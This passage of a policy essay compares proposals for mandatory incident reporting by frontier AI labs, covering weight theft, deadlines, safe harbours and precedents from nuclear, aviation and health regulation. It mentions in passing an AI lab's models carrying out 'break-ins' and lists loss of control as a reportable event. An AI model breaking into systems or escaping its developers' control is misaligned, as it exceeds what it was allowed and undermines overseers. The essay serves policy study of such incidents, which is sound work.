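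Labs could instead report minor incidents in bulk. Mitch and colleagues outline a model regime in which labs would have 72 hours to report significant incidents, such as unauthorised access or copied data. Every quarter, labs would also summarise lesser incidents, such as attempted intrusions, along with their detection times. Over-reporting is a good objection to a single broad duty to report, but a much weaker one to a two-tier system.

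Early reports are often wrong. Anthropic's first explanation of its models' break-ins, for example, was partly wrong. The Forum says that deadlines cause this problem when they are set as if the company has already found the root cause. The usual solution is to ask for less information at first. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) says that airlines must notify the US accident investigator immediately but need to describe the damage only "so far as is known". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the European Commission, in its form, asks for the likely cause first and the definitive cause in the final report.

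A short report can still mislead officials if a lab writes that its weights are safe and they move on to other work. Labs should have to state on the form what they checked as well as what they found.

A store of incident reports is also a target, because a file explaining how someone reached the weights at each lab would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. Kolt and colleagues worry that criminals could intercept the reports or that recipients could misuse them. They suggest leaving a model's architecture and training methods out of the reports and letting labs send the most dangerous details to only some agencies. The first notice of a theft doesn't need to describe how the thief got in. Investigators could read those details at the lab, though this would make cases harder to compare.

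The most serious objection to mandatory reporting is that it may lead labs to stop looking for incidents. A deadline that starts at discovery gives them no reason to look harder. Kolt and colleagues expect that a duty to disclose safety test results would deter some developers from testing rigorously. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in any law that requires reports based on risk assessments but sets no minimum standard for those assessments.

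One remedy is to require labs to look for incidents, with rules on monitoring, logging and outside tests. Another is to reduce the consequences they face when they find one. Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours, which protect a company from legal liability arising from its reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests similar protection, or credit with regulators, for firms that disclose near misses. Chatzipanagiotis, whose work *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises, would separate reporting from liability altogether and have independent bodies investigate, as in aviation. Lenient treatment will do little if a lab doesn't monitor its systems, so a law probably needs both remedies.

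The last common objection is that agencies may lack the staff to act. The office that enforces HIPAA, the US health data law, lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while breaches and complaints rose substantially, according to Mitch and colleagues. At one point it had only 60 investigators. But HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, and an agency overseeing frontier AI labs would deal with perhaps a dozen. It would need few people, though they would have to understand both training clusters and intelligence work.

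It also matters which agency receives the reports. Arnold and Llerena fear that the reports will sit in a state office with little power to act, and they criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing companies' assessments of their internal models.

### Three designs

Arnold and Llerena's proposal is the broadest. Labs would report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. They would also report other events likely to change what the government knows about the risks, such as an unexpected security failure or a sign of advanced hacking ability. The list could cover many kinds of events because the first notice could be very short. Some events stop being informative once people understand them, so an agency could revise the list, within limits.

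The agency would need that power from the start. An engineer on call at night can't easily judge which events would change a government's understanding, so they would need a list of examples.

The Forum prefers definitions that companies can apply consistently, tied to thresholds or types of harm and written with the companies' input. It would leave near misses to voluntary reporting. Its advice is less complete than the other two proposals because it doesn't specify a deadline or an agency.

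Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wants companies to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This would be a structured argument, with evidence, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, for example by helping with a major cyberattack. Any later event that weakened a claim in the document would count as an incident, and the company would have 24 hours from discovering it to tell the government, through a phone line or mailbox that someone always monitors.

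This gives staff something specific to check an event against, although Ortega does not say how strong the evidence must be before a claim counts as weakened. He also concedes that companies would want to make as few claims as possible, and suggests that the agency review each case before release.

| | Arnold and Llerena | Frontier Model Forum | Ortega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Theft or loss of control, even without harm; other revealing failures | Precisely defined events tied to thresholds or types of harm | Any event that weakens a claim in the national security case |
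| Deadline | No fixed number of hours; short notice first where speed matters, details later | No fixed number; enough time for thorough analysis | 24 hours from discovery |
| Recipient | Agencies able to act, often federal ones | A designated authority | A government agency |
| Use | Investigate, inform policy, warn others | Awareness and oversight | Contain the incident, find its cause, order fixes at all relevant companies |
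| Silent theft of weights | Reportable | Reportable only if the definition includes it | Depends on the model and the claims |

Suppose a lab discovers that someone copied the weights of its best model three weeks earlier. Nobody has been hurt, nobody has demanded a ransom, and no copy has appeared online.

Under Arnold and Llerena's design, the lab has to report the theft in a short notice, then send a fuller account later. The agency's rules set the deadline for the notice, but a theft like this is probably one of the few severe incidents that Arnold and Llerena accept should be reported quickly. Federal officials could then warn other labs that use the same suppliers.

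Under the Forum's approach, whether a lab must report the theft of a model's weights depends on the wording of the definition. If legislators require physical injury, as three states have, the lab does not have to tell any government, though it might warn the Forum's other members. If the definition includes "copying a frontier model's weights", the lab has to report the theft, and few definitions could be more precise. The Forum's argument for precision is therefore compatible with requiring labs to report a theft before it causes harm. The EU's Code of Practice already lists such thefts.

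Under Ortega's design, whether the lab must report the theft depends on the case it wrote for the model. If the lab has released the model and argued that it could help a hacker but that its safeguards would prevent this, the lab must report the theft by Wednesday morning, because a thief with the weights can remove the safeguards, which weakens the claim. If the lab argued instead that the model was not capable of helping a hacker, the claim still holds and the theft may not be an incident. If the model is unreleased, there is probably no case to check, because the proposal covers public deployment, though Ortega notes that companies could also write cases for internal models. Legislators could close both gaps by requiring cases for internal models and making every case include the claim that only authorised people have the weights.

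None of the three designs produces a report if the lab never notices the theft. Ortega explicitly leaves aside how actively companies should search for incidents. Mitch and colleagues' model regime does more to address undetected thefts because it combines the duty to report with inspections and government penetration tests.

### Lessons from other industries

Mitch and colleagues studied seven US regimes that make companies follow security rules, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals, health care and card payments. Reports were useful when regulators used them to decide where to inspect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires plants to report events that could compromise their security, and focuses its inspections on plants where these events are repeated or serious.

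Organisations' assessments of their own security have been unreliable when nobody checked them. US health regulators at first relied mainly on such assessments, but when they began auditing a sample of organisations, they found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some didn't use multifactor login. Outside checks can also be superficial. In the payment card industry, some of the automated scanners used to certify companies missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws passed.

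The electricity industry offers a precedent for mandatory rules. Its own standards body ran a voluntary scheme for years, but some companies didn't fully comply, so the body asked Congress for legal powers and received them in 2005. Those powers covered reliability and security standards rather than incident reports, but the case shows that an industry group may come to want mandatory rules when some members don't fully comply with voluntary ones.

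Publicity can add pressure, as when the health department lists breaches that affect more than 500 people on a website known as the "wall of shame". Such public listing conflicts with the confidentiality Arnold and Llerena want for labs. Mitch and colleagues' model regime would publish common problems each year without naming labs, but there are so few labs that readers could often guess which ones were involved.

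The study could not establish which regime produced the best security because there is little public data on how secure the companies are. It is better evidence about whether companies followed the rules than about whether following them stopped attacks.

Nuclear power is the best counterexample to the Forum's view that voluntary reporting suits near misses. In 2024 a plant in Connecticut had to report that a secondary barrier against radiation had been out of operation for eight hours, even though there was no sign of a meltdown. But the nuclear regulator has a detailed list of the safety systems that matter. Nobody has an equally settled list for AI, so a broad duty to report near misses would be harder to apply.

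Aviation combines mandatory reporting with lenient treatment of people who report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes an EU regulation that has both mandatory and voluntary reporting, protects reporters from punishment and requires identifying details to be removed. In the United States, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the aviation regulator, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Pilots can therefore report a mistake without first admitting it to their regulator.

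These examples show that such systems can be administered, but not how many accidents reporting has prevented, which neither Ortega nor Mitch and colleagues measure. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear regulator stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. This is good evidence for giving regulators the power to investigate and change rules, but weak evidence for a duty to report, because the accident was already public knowledge. Counting reports wouldn't show whether reporting prevents accidents either, since a rise could mean more accidents or more honest reporting.

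### Threat intelligence

The case for mandatory sharing is much weaker for threat intelligence than for incidents. A lab can report an incident by filling in a form, but threat intelligence is useful when people answer each other's questions, often about a clue that neither side understands yet. A law could make a lab send a list of network addresses, but it could hardly make an engineer phone a competitor about something that looked odd. If everything a lab shares could lead to a penalty, its lawyers will tell it to share only what the law requires.

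The government would also have to improve its side of the exchange. Interviewees told Mitch and colleagues that official warnings were sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that it was confusing to deal with so many agencies. The study recommends giving labs a single federal contact and discussing what they need before building another platform. Forcing labs to send more material would fix neither problem, and might make useful warnings harder to find.

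A voluntary exchange lets some labs receive information without contributing any. Kolt and colleagues would share information only with developers that contribute. That is fair, but it could leave a lab that doesn't contribute unaware of an attack, and the public would suffer if someone stole its model. An exchange could keep its detailed research for contributors and still send urgent warnings to everyone.

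Governments can make some reporting about an intrusion mandatory and leave the rest voluntary. For example, a lab would have to report that someone copied its weights, but its engineers could decide which clues to discuss with other labs, and when.

### Facts and costs

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Nobody knows how many reports a given definition would produce, whether a reporting requirement would make labs search less thoroughly for incidents, or how often an early warning would prevent harm. Legislators could start with a short list of reportable events and review it after two years. They could count how many reports led an agency to act, and use regular red-team exercises to check whether labs had become worse at detecting intruders.

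Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Suppose, for illustration, that a duty costs the labs and the government $10 million a year each, and that a timely report could prevent a loss of $1 billion. The benefits exceed the cost if the duty prevents such a loss more than once in 50 years. Someone who expects it to prevent one every 500 years will oppose it for a factual reason. A lab might expect it to prevent one every ten years and still object, because the lab would pay part of the cost while most of the benefit went to other people.

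The burden also differs between companies. Mitch and colleagues report that small defence contractors, especially those with fewer than 50 employees, struggle with security rules that larger firms can afford to follow. Most frontier labs are far bigger, so this finding supports limiting the duty to report by size or capability, or helping small developers comply, more than it supports exempting everyone.

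Legal protection for reports could also shift losses onto victims, depending on what it covers. If a law only barred the use of a lab's first notice as evidence in court, victims would lose little, because they could still use the lab's logs and question its staff. If it protected the lab from claims over the incident itself, the government might get more reports, but victims would bear their own losses.
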